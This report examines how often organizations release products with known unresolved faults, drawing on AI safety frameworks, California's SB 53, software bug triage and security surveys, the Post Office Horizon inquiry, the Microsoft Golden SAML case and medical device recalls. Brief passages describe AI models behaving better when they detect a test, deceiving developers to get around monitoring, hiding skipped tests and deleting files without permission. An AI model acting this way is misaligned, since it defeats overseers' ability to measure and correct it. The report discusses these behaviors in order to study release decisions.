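# How often organizations ship systems with known unresolved failure modes

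## What counts as releasing a known failure mode?

A known unresolved failure mode is a way a product can fail that someone in the organization had documented but nobody had fixed when the organization released the product or kept it on sale. It may be a bug listed in a software company's tracker, a medical implant battery that runs down early, a car part that breaks under load, or an unwanted behavior in an AI model that testers recorded before launch. Few complex products are free of such faults, and engineers routinely decide which ones can wait. It is much harder to find out how often organizations release products with serious ones.

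The question bears on AI because many safety plans assume that a developer who finds a serious problem before release will act on it. Several companies have put this assumption in writing in a safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which safeguards, delays or halts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the "if-then commitments" at the core of these frameworks, under which the developer takes a given step if a model reaches a given threshold. In the frameworks the report tabulates, Meta commits to not releasing a model at its "high" risk level and to stopping development at "critical", and OpenAI commits to halting development at its own "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. Most of the thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, though Google's framework also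 covers misalignment, and xAI's and Naver's cover loss of control. The report adds that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Outsiders mostly have to take that decision on trust, so it is worth studying how firms in older industries have behaved.

### Terms

Release means making a product available to users outside the organization. Use by the organization's own staff is internal use. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, makes nearly the same distinction. A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count. The distinction matters because the newest systems often go to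 a company's own staff first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that far less is known about how developers make decisions about internal use than about how they make decisions about public release.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, but the looser definition is enough for most purposes. An alignment problem is a tendency of an AI model to act against the intentions of its developer or user, for instance by deceiving them or exceeding the authority they gave it. A model that hides from its user that it skipped a test has an alignment problem. Simple mistakes, such as getting a date wrong, don't count. Developers report these problems in a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, test results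 and known problems at release.

A recall is the correction or removal of a product already sold, because it is unsafe or breaks a rule. The product need not be returned, since a repair or refund may be enough. A recall also doesn't prove that the maker acted voluntarily. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the guide to the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems, a firm may start a recall on its own at any time, or after the agency notifies it of a problem, makes a formal request or issues an order. Restraint is the narrower term for a developer's decision to delay, limit, withhold or withdraw a product because of a known problem, without an order to do so. Time to recall can be measured from when the maker becomes aware of the defect or from when a regulator opens an investigation, so the same case can look quick or slow depending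 on the starting point. A related measure for software is security debt, the known vulnerabilities that an organization has left unfixed for more than a year.

### Degrees of knowledge

People say "the company knew" about four quite different situations.

In the mildest case, the company knew of a general hazard of the technology. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), the reporting rules of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, use the example of a knife. Its blade can injure someone badly, but a blunt knife would be useless, so the Commission does not treat the sharpness as a defect. It does treat as defective a kite made of electrically conductive material, which looks attractive but can electrocute a person if it tangles in power lines. The Commission weighs the usefulness of the risky feature against the danger, and considers how obvious the danger is and how good the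 warnings are. Similarly, it is common knowledge that language models sometimes invent facts and that determined users can talk them past their safeguards. Releasing a model with only this knowledge does not count here as releasing a known failure mode. It does count if the developer's testers have found a particular kind of request that makes the model delete a user's files without permission.

A stronger case is a warning by one employee, who has seen or inferred a specific problem that nobody has confirmed. Under CPSC's *Imputed knowledge* (2014), the Commission treats a firm as having reportable information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to grasp its significance. According to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026), the firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, but generally has up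 to 10 business days to investigate if it is unsure whether the information qualifies. These rules help a regulator learn of possible problems early. Such a warning is weaker evidence about a decision to release a product, because it may never have reached the people who decided and because large firms also receive warnings that turn out to be wrong. A written warning about a specific failure barely meets the definition of a known failure mode and should carry less weight than a test result.

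A fault is documented and reproduced when testers have written down the conditions under which the product fails and have made it fail again. They know the fault exists, though they may not know how often it will occur in ordinary use. Because AI models' answers vary from run to run, reproducing a fault in one usually means measuring how often it occurs over many trials. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and if a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate will understate the problem.

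The strongest degree is a fault whose residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, was formally accepted by managers with the authority to do so. Safety standards ask for this acceptance. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which a firm sets its criteria in advance, compares its findings with them, and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and assesses it again. If the risk stays too high, the firm is supposed to halt deployment or recall what it has already released. They also note that the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation, whereas frontier developers set their own thresholds and apply them in different ways.

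A signature accepting a known risk is the best proof that an organization knew about it, but it can be poor proof of misconduct, since the risk may be tiny. Counting cases from such records can also make a careful firm that documents every known fault look worse than a careless firm that writes nothing down.

### Timing and seriousness

A firm has released a known unresolved failure mode if it knew of a fault before the first sale, or if it learned of the fault from customers and went on selling. Holding back before launch delays the product, while stopping sales later interrupts an existing business and perhaps means admitting liability. Public files often fail to separate the two cases. For example, the *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car regulator, explains that a US car maker files its recall report once it has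 determined that a safety defect is present. The file starts at that point, so evidence of what engineers suspected in the years before has to come from other sources.

A problem that users discover after an AI model is released counts as known before release for the next version, if the developer has not fixed it by then.

Seriousness matters even more to any count, because trivial faults vastly outnumber serious ones. NHTSA reserves the term "safety defect" for problems that pose a risk to motor vehicle safety. A Transport Canada guide, *Vehicle Defects and Recalls*, classifies wiper arms that may fall off, wiring that may start a fire and air bags that deploy when they shouldn't as safety problems, but not broken radios, poor paint or rust on body panels. CPSC considers how many defective units are in circulation as well as how bad the injury could be, so a fault that rarely hurts anyone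 can still become a substantial hazard in a product that millions of people use.

The threshold for a serious fault differs widely between fields. CPSC presumes an injury to be serious if it keeps someone away from work or school for more than a day. The "catastrophic risk" that triggers most duties in California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An AI model could therefore have a fault that a toy maker would have to report but that falls far below California's threshold. A reasonable middle course is to call a fault, including an alignment problem, serious if it could injure people, cause large losses or give attackers a way in.

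### The release rate

Among products found to have a serious problem before release, the release rate is the share released with the problem unfixed. It would be the best measure of whether firms hold products back. It equals R / (R + H), where R is the number released with the problem unfixed and H is the number held back, either for repair or permanently. Recall files and accident records cannot be used to calculate it because they include only some of the products counted in R and none of those counted in H.

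In an invented example, firms in industry A find a serious problem in 200 products before release. They hold back 160 and release 40, of which 10 cause visible harm. Another 20 products cause harm through faults that nobody had found. Firms in industry B find serious problems in only 50 products, hold back 10 and release 40. The same numbers of products then cause harm as in A.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
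|---|---|---|
| Products with a serious problem found before release | 200 | 50 |
| Held back | 160 | 10 |
| Released with the problem unfixed | 40 | 40 |
| Released with a known problem and visibly harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful through an unknown fault | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful products in the public file | 30 | 30 |
| Release rate | 20% | 80% |

The public file is the same in both columns, with 30 harmful products, 10 of which had a fault the maker knew about. Yet firms in A released one time in five and firms in B released four times in five, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the public file.

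The release rate is the chance that a maker releases a product, given that it knows of a fault. The file's only percentage is the third of harmful products that had a known fault. This measures how often the maker knew, given that harm occurred, so it can't be used as the release rate. If the number of harmful products with unknown faults rose from 20 to 90, the share with a known fault would fall from a third to a tenth, but the release rate would not change.

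This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some cases enter the record, usually those that ended in visible harm. Whether it raises or lowers the estimated rate depends on which cases are missing. In industry A, the true release rate is 20%. Someone who knows only the 10 notorious products will conclude that firms release every time, because all 10 went on sale. Someone who also knows of the 160 products held back, but not of the 30 that went out with a problem and hurt nobody, will put the rate at 10 in 170, or about 6%.

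The FDA receives several hundred thousand reports of device problems a year, but it cautions that these reports cannot establish how often problems occur, because many go unreported and nobody knows how often each device is used. Calculating a release rate would also require the number of devices that makers abandoned or repaired before sale, which is missing too.

Even when all the numbers are available, the release rate covers only problems that firms found. A low rate is therefore reassuring only where testing is thorough, because a company that barely tests its products will find few problems and may score well while its customers discover the rest.

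### Hindsight, vague questions and cancelled products

Lawsuits reveal internal documents that no regulator's file contains, which makes them a rich source on what firms knew. But they come after the harm. In a review of research on hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs (2012) note that the law of many nations allows courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time, which people find very hard to do.

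Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their scenario, a city could hire an operator to stay on duty through the winter and raise a new drawbridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. This follows the standard legal test of negligence, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Some participants heard the evidence at a planning meeting, and the others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood. In the planning group, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of the trial group thought the city should have done so. A judge's instruction to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes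 made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

The participants were students who decided alone, and people are readier to assign blame at a trial than in a planning meeting, so the gap may be a different size in real juries. Hindsight also biases professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

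In the drawbridge story, the evidence included a memorandum from a city engineer's office that listed flooding among several hazards of the bridge, and a witness for the city who called the engineer overzealous. The memorandum is one warning among many before a flood, but afterwards it can look like proof that the city knew. Hindsight does not change the date on a document, so the existence of a warning before release is fairly solid evidence. But hindsight does make the warning seem clearer than it was, which will tend to shift the degree of knowledge assigned to a case from "an employee warned" towards "the company knew".

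Surveys can cover products that never hurt anyone, so researchers don't have to wait for harm to occur. But a broadly worded question can group very different releases together. If developers are asked whether they have ever released code with known vulnerabilities, those at a firm that once let a minor one through and those at a firm that routinely ignores severe ones can all truthfully answer yes. The resulting percentage is a share of respondents, which readers easily mistake for a share of products.

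Cancelled products are the hardest cases to find, because reporting duties generally begin when a product is released. The CPSC rules apply to products that firms have distributed in commerce, FDA collects reports on marketed devices, and SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model. A firm that drops a dangerous design in the laboratory does not have to announce it. It may choose to if the announcement would reflect well on it, so the cancellations that become public are also a skewed sample.

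### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How many respondents admit to releasing products with known faults, including harmless ones | The share of products affected, or how serious the faults were, unless the questions ask for this |
| Scan (an automated search of software for listed vulnerabilities) | Which faults are present, and often for how long | Whether the owner knew of them at release |
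| Recall file | The defect, the number of units and the date of the maker's decision | Products held back, and faulty products that nobody recalled |
| Inquiry | Who knew what, and when, from internal papers and testimony | How typical the case is |
| System card | What a developer found before release and chose to report | Models that never came out, and problems the developer missed or left out |

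Inquiries come closest to establishing how much an organization knew in a single case. But they usually follow disasters, and hindsight affects investigators as it affects juries. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have often named hindsight as an obstacle to learning from accident reports. An inquiry can establish that a firm released a product with a documented fault, but not whether the firm had held back many other products with known faults.

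System cards have an advantage over everything else in the table because the developer states what it knew at release, before any harm and without a lawsuit. But developers publish system cards for models they release, so the release rate among models whose card reports a serious unfixed problem is necessarily close to 100%. That rate doesn't show how many models the same developer delayed or dropped.

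The developer also largely decides the contents. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and permits them to redact trade secrets and security details. It does not require them to list alignment problems that fall short of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information from them, starting in 2027. If a developer provokes deception in a test and then releases the model, the public will probably learn of the deception only if the system card discloses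 it.

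## How often is software released with known defects?

Almost all large programs ship with known defects, because developers find more than they have time to fix and consider many of them minor. Some of the defects they ship are serious. In recent surveys, between 62% and 81% of respondents said their organizations had knowingly shipped insecure code, and automated scans find security flaws more than a year old at most of the organizations tested. These figures don't measure how often companies release software despite known defects, because they don't count the products that companies held back.

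### How bug triage works

Software teams decide what to do about defects through triage, a term borrowed from the sorting of patients by urgency. When a tester, a user or a scanning tool reports a fault, someone logs it with the conditions under which it appears. The team tries to reproduce the fault and rates it for severity (how much harm it does) and frequency (how often users encounter it). A rare bug that destroys documents usually ranks high, while a misspelled menu item that everyone sees ranks low.

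For security flaws, ratings use the likelihood of an attack instead of frequency. In the *2026 State of Software Security*, a report by Veracode, which sells security testing, about 19.5% of flaws had high or very high severity, but only 11.3% were both that severe and likely to be attacked. Ratings also depend on where the software runs. For its *State of DevSecOps* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog rescored "critical" vulnerabilities in third-party code libraries based on whether the service was in live use, whether it was open to the internet and how likely an attack was. Only 18% stayed critical.

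After rating a defect, the team fixes it, defers it to a later version or waives it (accepts it as it is). A ProPublica investigation describes how this worked at Microsoft's Security Response Center, which receives vulnerability reports and decides which ones the company needs to address. Former employees said the center had too few people for the hundreds or even thousands of reports that arrived each month. Staff would often tell researchers that a fix would come in "v-next", the next version of the product, which could be years away. Dustin Childs, who used to work there, said staff learned, because of the shortage, to look for ways to get to "won't fix".

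Before release, managers compare open defects with the release criteria, such as a rule that no defect rated "critical" may remain. If one remains, they can delay the product, remove the affected feature or grant an exception. How strict the rule is in practice depends on who can grant exceptions and how defects are rated, since a team can satisfy the rule by downgrading a defect to "moderate" without fixing it.

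Release criteria are hard to set for a large product. Statistical methods for deciding when software is ready need a fairly stable set of tests that resembles ordinary use. Murphy and Levidow (2000), in *Windows 2000 Dependability*, explain that Microsoft could not use such a method for Windows 2000 because testers kept changing the tests until release, as trial users configured the system in unforeseen ways and hardware makers sent new devices. Murphy and Levidow, both of Microsoft, write that the company looked for research on setting release criteria and found little or none.

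Deferring a fix is also easier when another version is coming. Theimer explains in *Software Development at Microsoft* that the company gave its projects fixed resources and usually made them cut features rather than delay the product much. Managers could accept this because a missing feature could go into the next release. The same reasoning applies to a bug fix, except that customers still have the bug until then.

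### The Windows 2000 memo

In February 2000, days before Microsoft launched Windows 2000, a reporter at the trade publication Smart Reseller obtained an internal memo about its defects. *Well, the word is out* (2000), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, quotes the resulting story. In the memo, a Windows development leader wrote that customers did not want to buy products with "over 63,000 potential known defects" and that they wanted the defects corrected. Microsoft replied that "all software ships with issues" and that none of its earlier products had been tested as rigorously.

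Microsoft expected about 28,000 of the 63,000 items on its Windows 2000 bug list to be real or potentially troublesome, according to both The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) and Maunder's *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000* (2000). The Register reported that the list included 21,000 "postponed" bugs and 28,000 changes that programmers had not made, mostly where the code worked less elegantly than Microsoft wanted. Maunder gave the second category as 27,000 comments in the code that marked unfinished work or forgotten problems, and wrote that even the postponed items ranged from real bugs to "mere feature creep". Windows 2000 had roughly 29 million lines of code, by Theimer's figure, so Microsoft's estimate comes to about one probable problem per thousand lines.

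Microsoft tested the operating system extensively. Murphy and Levidow put the cost at $162 million and count eight million machine hours of stress tests, with more than 1,500 machines running every night in the last weeks. But an operating system must work with a vast number of combinations of hardware and other companies' programs, some of which do not follow their own specifications. Theimer notes that even trials with hundreds of thousands of users cover only a fraction of these combinations.

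Fixing every bug in the operating system would probably also have prevented only a small share of customers' server restarts. Murphy and Levidow examined the restarts of 1,180 servers that ran the previous version, Windows NT 4.0, at one customer's site. About 65% of the restarts were planned, for example to install software, and 14% followed a system failure. Separate bug reports to Microsoft attributed 43% of system failures to the core of Windows NT, and most of the rest to other companies' software and faulty hardware. Multiplying 14% by 43% suggests that better operating system code could have prevented at most 6% of restarts. The estimate is rough because it combines two sets of data and some planned restarts served to install bug fixes. Still, it shows why a manager might work on making installation easier before fixing minor defects.

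According to Murphy and Levidow, customers reported proportionally fewer bugs in Windows 2000 than in any earlier Microsoft operating system. This is an early judgment by Microsoft's own staff, but it fits the view that a long defect list is a poor indicator of quality.

Some of the known faults were serious, however. Directions on Microsoft's *First Windows 2000 Hotfix Released* (2000) reported that Microsoft issued a fix for three critical bugs on launch day. Their effects included a security hole and possible damage to Word and Excel documents. Microsoft had found and fixed one of the three in Windows NT 4 nearly a year before it finished the Windows 2000 code, but the people who approved Windows 2000 may not have known that the fault was still there.

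### What organizations admit in surveys

The most widely quoted figures on how often firms knowingly release insecure software come from an annual survey that the polling firm Censuswide conducts for Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in code. Cybersecurity Dive reported that about 80% of firms in the 2025 survey admitted to knowingly releasing vulnerable code "sometimes or often", up from about two-thirds a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code* (2026) gives that year's share as 75%. CIO Influence's *62% of Companies Admit to Shipping Insecure Code* (2025) reports on a smaller survey by Cypress Data Defense, which sells application security services.

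| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx, 2025 | 514 chief information security officers, 501 application security managers and 504 developers in nine countries | Their organization sometimes or often releases code it knows is vulnerable | 81% |
| Checkmarx, 2026 | 2,350 people in the same three roles in 14 countries | Their organization often or sometimes deploys code it knows is vulnerable | 75% |
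| Cypress Data Defense, 2025 | 250 senior IT and security leaders in North America | Pushing insecure code into live use under deadline pressure | 62% |

In the 2025 Checkmarx survey, 38% of respondents said that vulnerable code was released to meet a business, feature or deadline requirement. The top reasons in 2026 were a belief that existing controls would limit the risk, a hope that nobody would discover the vulnerability (30%) and a deadline (27%). A team that relies on a firewall to block an attack has at least considered the remaining risk, though it may have misjudged it, while a team that hopes nobody will notice has simply left its customers exposed.

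At least 43 of the 75 percentage points must come from people who answered "sometimes". Checkmarx's *Just Launched*, a summary of the 2026 results, reports that 32% of developers answered "often", the highest share of the three roles, so the share among all respondents can't be higher than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Majority of Organizations Ship Vulnerable Code, Study Finds* (2025) reports that 32% of respondents in Europe and 24% in North America answered "often" in the 2025 survey.

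The respondents may also be wrong about what their organizations do. In 2026, 11% of security officers said their organization had gone a year without a breach, compared with 8% of developers and 1% of application security managers. If the three groups work at similar companies, some of them must be misinformed or define "breach" differently. They may well define "vulnerable code" differently too. In the Cypress survey, 58% of respondents reported that security scanners frequently gave false positives, meaning warnings about flaws that don't exist or don't matter. Some of the code that respondents describe as insecure may therefore be harmless.

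Both sponsors profit if readers conclude that insecure code is everywhere, and they chose the questions and the headlines. Checkmarx used an outside polling firm, which protects against careless sampling but not against a broad question. But respondents have a motive to underreport releasing vulnerable code, because admitting it is embarrassing even in confidence. The surveys make it likely that most organizations with a software security team have knowingly released some vulnerable code, but they can't support a more precise claim.

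The change from two-thirds to 81% and then to 75% is also hard to interpret. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) describes the latest change as a fall in the "amount" of vulnerable code that organizations knowingly shipped, but the survey measured the share of respondents who reported doing so. The survey also expanded from nine countries to 14 between the 81% and 75% results, so part of the fall may come from asking different people.

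Checkmarx also found that the practice was more common where AI wrote more of the code. The rate rose from 14% among organizations where AI wrote up to a fifth of the code in live use to 47% where it wrote more than four-fifths. These rates probably count only the answer "often", since every group is far below the overall 75%. AI tools may be adding flaws faster than developers can fix them, but the pattern could also arise because organizations with more mature security test more and so know about more of their flaws. Those that rated their own security as "highly mature" used the most AI-written code and reported one of the highest rates of shipping vulnerable code, at 42%.

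A few survey answers suggest that known flaws do hold up releases. In the Cypress survey, 60% of respondents said security issues were more likely than feature bugs to delay a launch. In the 2026 Checkmarx survey, 33% of developers said blocked releases were one of the consequences they face when they fail to fix a vulnerability. The surveys contain no other evidence of products being held back, and these answers don't show how many were.

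### What scanners find in running software

Scans avoid the problem of self-reporting. Veracode's report, which draws on 1.6 million applications that organizations tested through its platform, found security debt at 82% of organizations, up from 74% a year earlier. Critical security debt, which includes only flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable, affected 60% of organizations, up from 50%. Security debt was present in 49% of applications.

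Datadog examined tens of thousands of applications and found known exploitable vulnerabilities at 87% of organizations and in 40% of services (the separate programs that make up an online product). It checked only third-party libraries, so the figures exclude flaws in an organization's own code.

In both reports, the share of organizations is about twice the share of programs, because one flawed program is enough for an organization to be counted. If each service independently had a 40% chance of containing an exploitable vulnerability, an organization with four services would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of having at least one vulnerable service. Real services are not independent, and many organizations run far more than four, but the calculation shows how 87% of organizations can be affected even when most services are not. The shares of applications and services are therefore a better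 guide to how common the flaws are.

A known vulnerability in running software may have been discovered only after the software was released. Suppose a company releases a billing program in January with a library that has no reported faults. In June a researcher discovers and publishes a flaw in the library, and in July a scanner correctly lists the program as having a known vulnerability, although nobody knew of the flaw in January. Datadog points out that people can discover a vulnerability in any version of a library at any time. If the company reads the July result and keeps selling the program unchanged, it has a known unresolved failure mode from then on. The date of discovery will also matter in law, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will restrict the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

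Better tools for finding flaws reveal more defects that software makers did not know about at release. Checkmarx reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, an AI model that could discover and exploit long-standing vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Such discoveries will raise the number of known vulnerabilities even if companies become no more careless about what they release.

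Veracode's figures are better evidence than Datadog's of what organizations do about known flaws, because the flaws were found in testing that the organizations had signed up for. Half of all flaws were still open after 243 days, about 42% became security debt by staying open for more than a year, and 10% were open after five years. These figures reflect decisions to keep using or selling flawed software, not decisions to release it. Not every finding is a confirmed problem, because the data consists of raw scanner results. Veracode did exclude some obvious mistakes, such as scans of the wrong files that made thousands of flaws appear and then vanish.

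Some delays have a technical cause. Third-party code accounts for 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical security debt, and half the flaws Veracode found in third-party libraries were still open after 358 days. Often the flaw is in a library that the program uses only through another library. Updating the flawed library may break the one that depends on it, so the team has to rewrite and retest its own code before it can safely install the fix.

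### The Post Office Horizon system

The UK Post Office began installing the Horizon computer system in its branches in about September 1999. Horizon kept the branch accounts, and the Post Office held the postmasters who ran the branches liable for losses that the accounts showed. The *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report finds that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the rollout that bugs in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show losses or gains that did not exist.

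The finding about the Post Office is weaker. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is satisfied that a number of its employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. That version was in use until 2010, and the finding does not establish that they knew at the time of the rollout. "Should have known" is also a judgment about what people ought to have found out, not proof that they had documented the fault. So the evidence that anyone knew before release concerns some people at Fujitsu, and it does not establish that managers at either organization formally accepted the risk.

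The evidence that the Post Office and Fujitsu kept a faulty system in use is much stronger. Postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon reached their branches. In 2010 the Post Office replaced the first version with another from Fujitsu, Horizon Online, which also had bugs that produced false data, and the inquiry finds that employees of both organizations knew about them. Throughout the first version's use, the Post Office effectively maintained that the system's data was always accurate. From 2000 to 2013 it used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and others who worked in its branches. The inquiry concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands were held responsible for losses that never happened.

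The bugs appeared only "from time to time", and a triage team might reasonably have given an occasional accounting error a middling severity rating. If the Post Office had treated unexplained losses as possible software faults, most of them might have ended in a correction to the accounts. The harm became so great because the Post Office treated the data as proof of theft or fraud. A severity rating made at release can therefore be badly wrong if the team assumes that the customer will check the product's output. About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and the judge accepted their main arguments.

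### The Microsoft sign-in flaw

In the Microsoft case, the product was already widely used when an employee found the fault. According to ProPublica, Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, began investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016. After months of research, he found a weakness in Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services, which lets people log on once to use nearly all of their employer's programs.

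An attacker first had to break into a server on the organization's own premises, but could then steal the private key that the product used to confirm users' identities. With that key, the attacker could forge the digital tokens that identify users to a cloud service and pose as a user with the highest level of access. To the cloud service, the login looked normal. Harris and a colleague later realized that the forgery also bypassed extra security steps, such as a code sent to a phone.

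Harris took the problem to the Security Response Center, which declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first need access to the local server, and that this access was the "security boundary" that mattered. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time. Harris then proposed to the product team that Microsoft temporarily advise customers to turn off the single logon, which would mean they had to sign in twice.

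Harris said a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. The manager also said the change would disrupt federal employees, who logged on with smart cards, and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a very large government contract. Harris recalled being told the choice was "a business decision, not a technical one". Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time that the product team would not address the weakness. Microsoft did not dispute the details.

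Outsiders soon found the same weakness. In 2017, the security firm CyberArk described it under the name "Golden SAML" and demonstrated how an attack would work. Researchers from another firm, Mandiant, notified Microsoft in 2019 before showing the attack at a conference. In December 2020, four months after Harris left Microsoft, news broke that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by the company SolarWinds. Once inside their victims' networks, the hackers used the weakness Harris had reported to take data from several US federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single logon, as Harris had proposed about three years earlier.

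Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. He said Golden SAML had played a part in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, and that customers could have protected themselves better. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and was "aligned with the industry consensus".

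CyberArk itself lends some support to that last point, saying that other researchers were dismissive when it first raised the problem with them. The weakness looks more obviously dangerous now that the attack is widely known. But Microsoft's staff had a specific description of the fault and a workable temporary fix years before the harm, and after CyberArk's publication they also had a demonstration. Harris says the people he spoke to agreed that the problem was huge and disagreed only about fixing it quickly. The long-term replacement that the product team had promised him in 2017 reached customers in 2022.

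## How often are medical devices sold with known faults?

Makers of medical devices often sell products with minor faults they have documented, and US regulators allow this if the maker can justify the risk. It is harder to establish how often they sell devices with serious known faults. About a third of newly approved high-risk devices later had a serious recall, but most recall records don't include the date the maker first learned of the problem. That date is available from court papers and inspection reports in a few cases, including two in which the maker kept selling the device for years afterward.

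### How makers justify a known fault

Unlike most software companies, medical device makers have to explain some of their known faults to a regulator before they sell anything. They usually use the method in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. This method follows the cycle Ziosi and colleagues describe. The FDA's 2023 guidance on device software ranks the safeguards a maker can add.

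If a hospital pump sometimes delivers a drug too fast and the maker judges the risk too high, the best remedy is to change the design. The next best is a protective measure, such as an alarm that lets a nurse step in, and the weakest is a written warning. If the remaining risk is still too high and no further safeguard is possible, the maker can submit an analysis to show that the pump's benefits outweigh the risk, as they may if patients would die without the drug.

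The likelihood of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and a maker that guesses too low may leave out a safeguard the device needs. When no good estimate is possible, the FDA advises makers to assume the software will fail (a probability of 1) and consider how much harm would follow. A maker that follows this advice can't justify selling a device with a dangerous bug just by calling the bug rare.

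The maker submits a list of the remaining bugs, called "unresolved anomalies", with its application to sell the device. The FDA defines an unresolved anomaly as a defect that remains in the software because the maker judged, based on risk, that it was appropriate not to fix it. Each entry is therefore a fault the maker has formally accepted, which is the strongest degree of knowledge.

These submissions are mostly confidential, but some companies publish similar lists for their customers. For example, Analog Devices' *Known Anomalies for Clinicians* (2025) covers a wearable monitor that records the sounds and electrical signals of a patient's heart. The first entry, CPMAE-126, concerns the software that finds each heartbeat in the electrical trace. The table shows this entry alongside the items the FDA asks for.

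| What the FDA asks for | Entry CPMAE-126 |
|---|---|
| Description of the anomaly | The software sometimes returns the same location for more than one heartbeat |
| How the maker discovered it and, if possible, the cause | Not in the clinicians' list |
| Effect on safety and effectiveness | The system may be unable to calculate the strength of some heart sounds; this happens extremely rarely |
| Outcome of the evaluation | "Minor risk", the second-lowest rating |
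| Reason for not fixing it | The clinician gets no information instead of wrong information |

The monitor uses the spike in the electrical trace at each heartbeat to tell the first heart sound from the second. If it gets the spikes wrong, it can't separate the sounds, so it leaves the measurement out. The reason for accepting the bug is partly reasonable, since a doctor can see that a number is missing but not that one is wrong. A missing measurement could still matter if the patient was getting worse then, so the case for accepting the bug also depends partly on the claim that it is extremely rare.

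Most of the other entries are trivial, such as a misspelling of "steroid" in the mobile app. But Analog Devices gives the same "minor" rating to an out-of-date copyright year and to an autocomplete feature that could lead a user to enter the wrong details for a patient. The software also accepts vital signs dated in the future, which the company tolerates partly because it trains users to pick valid dates. As with the Post Office's Horizon system, such a rating is reliable only if people notice mistakes.

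Edwards Lifesciences' *HemoSphere Nano™ Monitor Release Notes* (2026) describe a more serious example. If someone repeatedly connects an incompatible cuff, the monitor has a critical fault and stops taking measurements, which is again obvious to the user. The company identifies the cause as a failure in converting the analog signal to digital, and tells users to disconnect the cuff, restart the monitor and attach a compatible one.

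Known faults are so normal in medical device software that reporting none can raise suspicion. Giese (2025), in *Unresolved Anomalies*, warns device makers preparing applications that the FDA may doubt they tested a complex device properly if they list no unresolved anomalies. Giese also notes that the list covers only faults that originate in software. A maker does not have to include a weak battery or a crumbling part, and the best-documented cases of makers selling devices with serious known faults involve hardware.

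### What the recall record shows

US medical device recalls are almost always the maker's decision. Makers started 3,934 recalls from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, all classed as voluntary, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The makers found the problem in 3,788 cases (96%), and the FDA found it in 145. In the remaining case, the FDA requested the recall and the maker agreed. The FDA can also order a recall, but it has done so only four times since it gained that power in 1990, and not since 1992.

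| Recall class | Danger from using the device | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 | 9% |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 | 88% |
| III | Harm is unlikely | 116 | 3% |

Companies make some "voluntary" recalls reluctantly. GAO reports that in 2023 an FDA investigator found that one company's warming blankets had overheated and burned people's skin, and that the company had not reported the burns as the law required. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, but the company did not begin its recall until that December.

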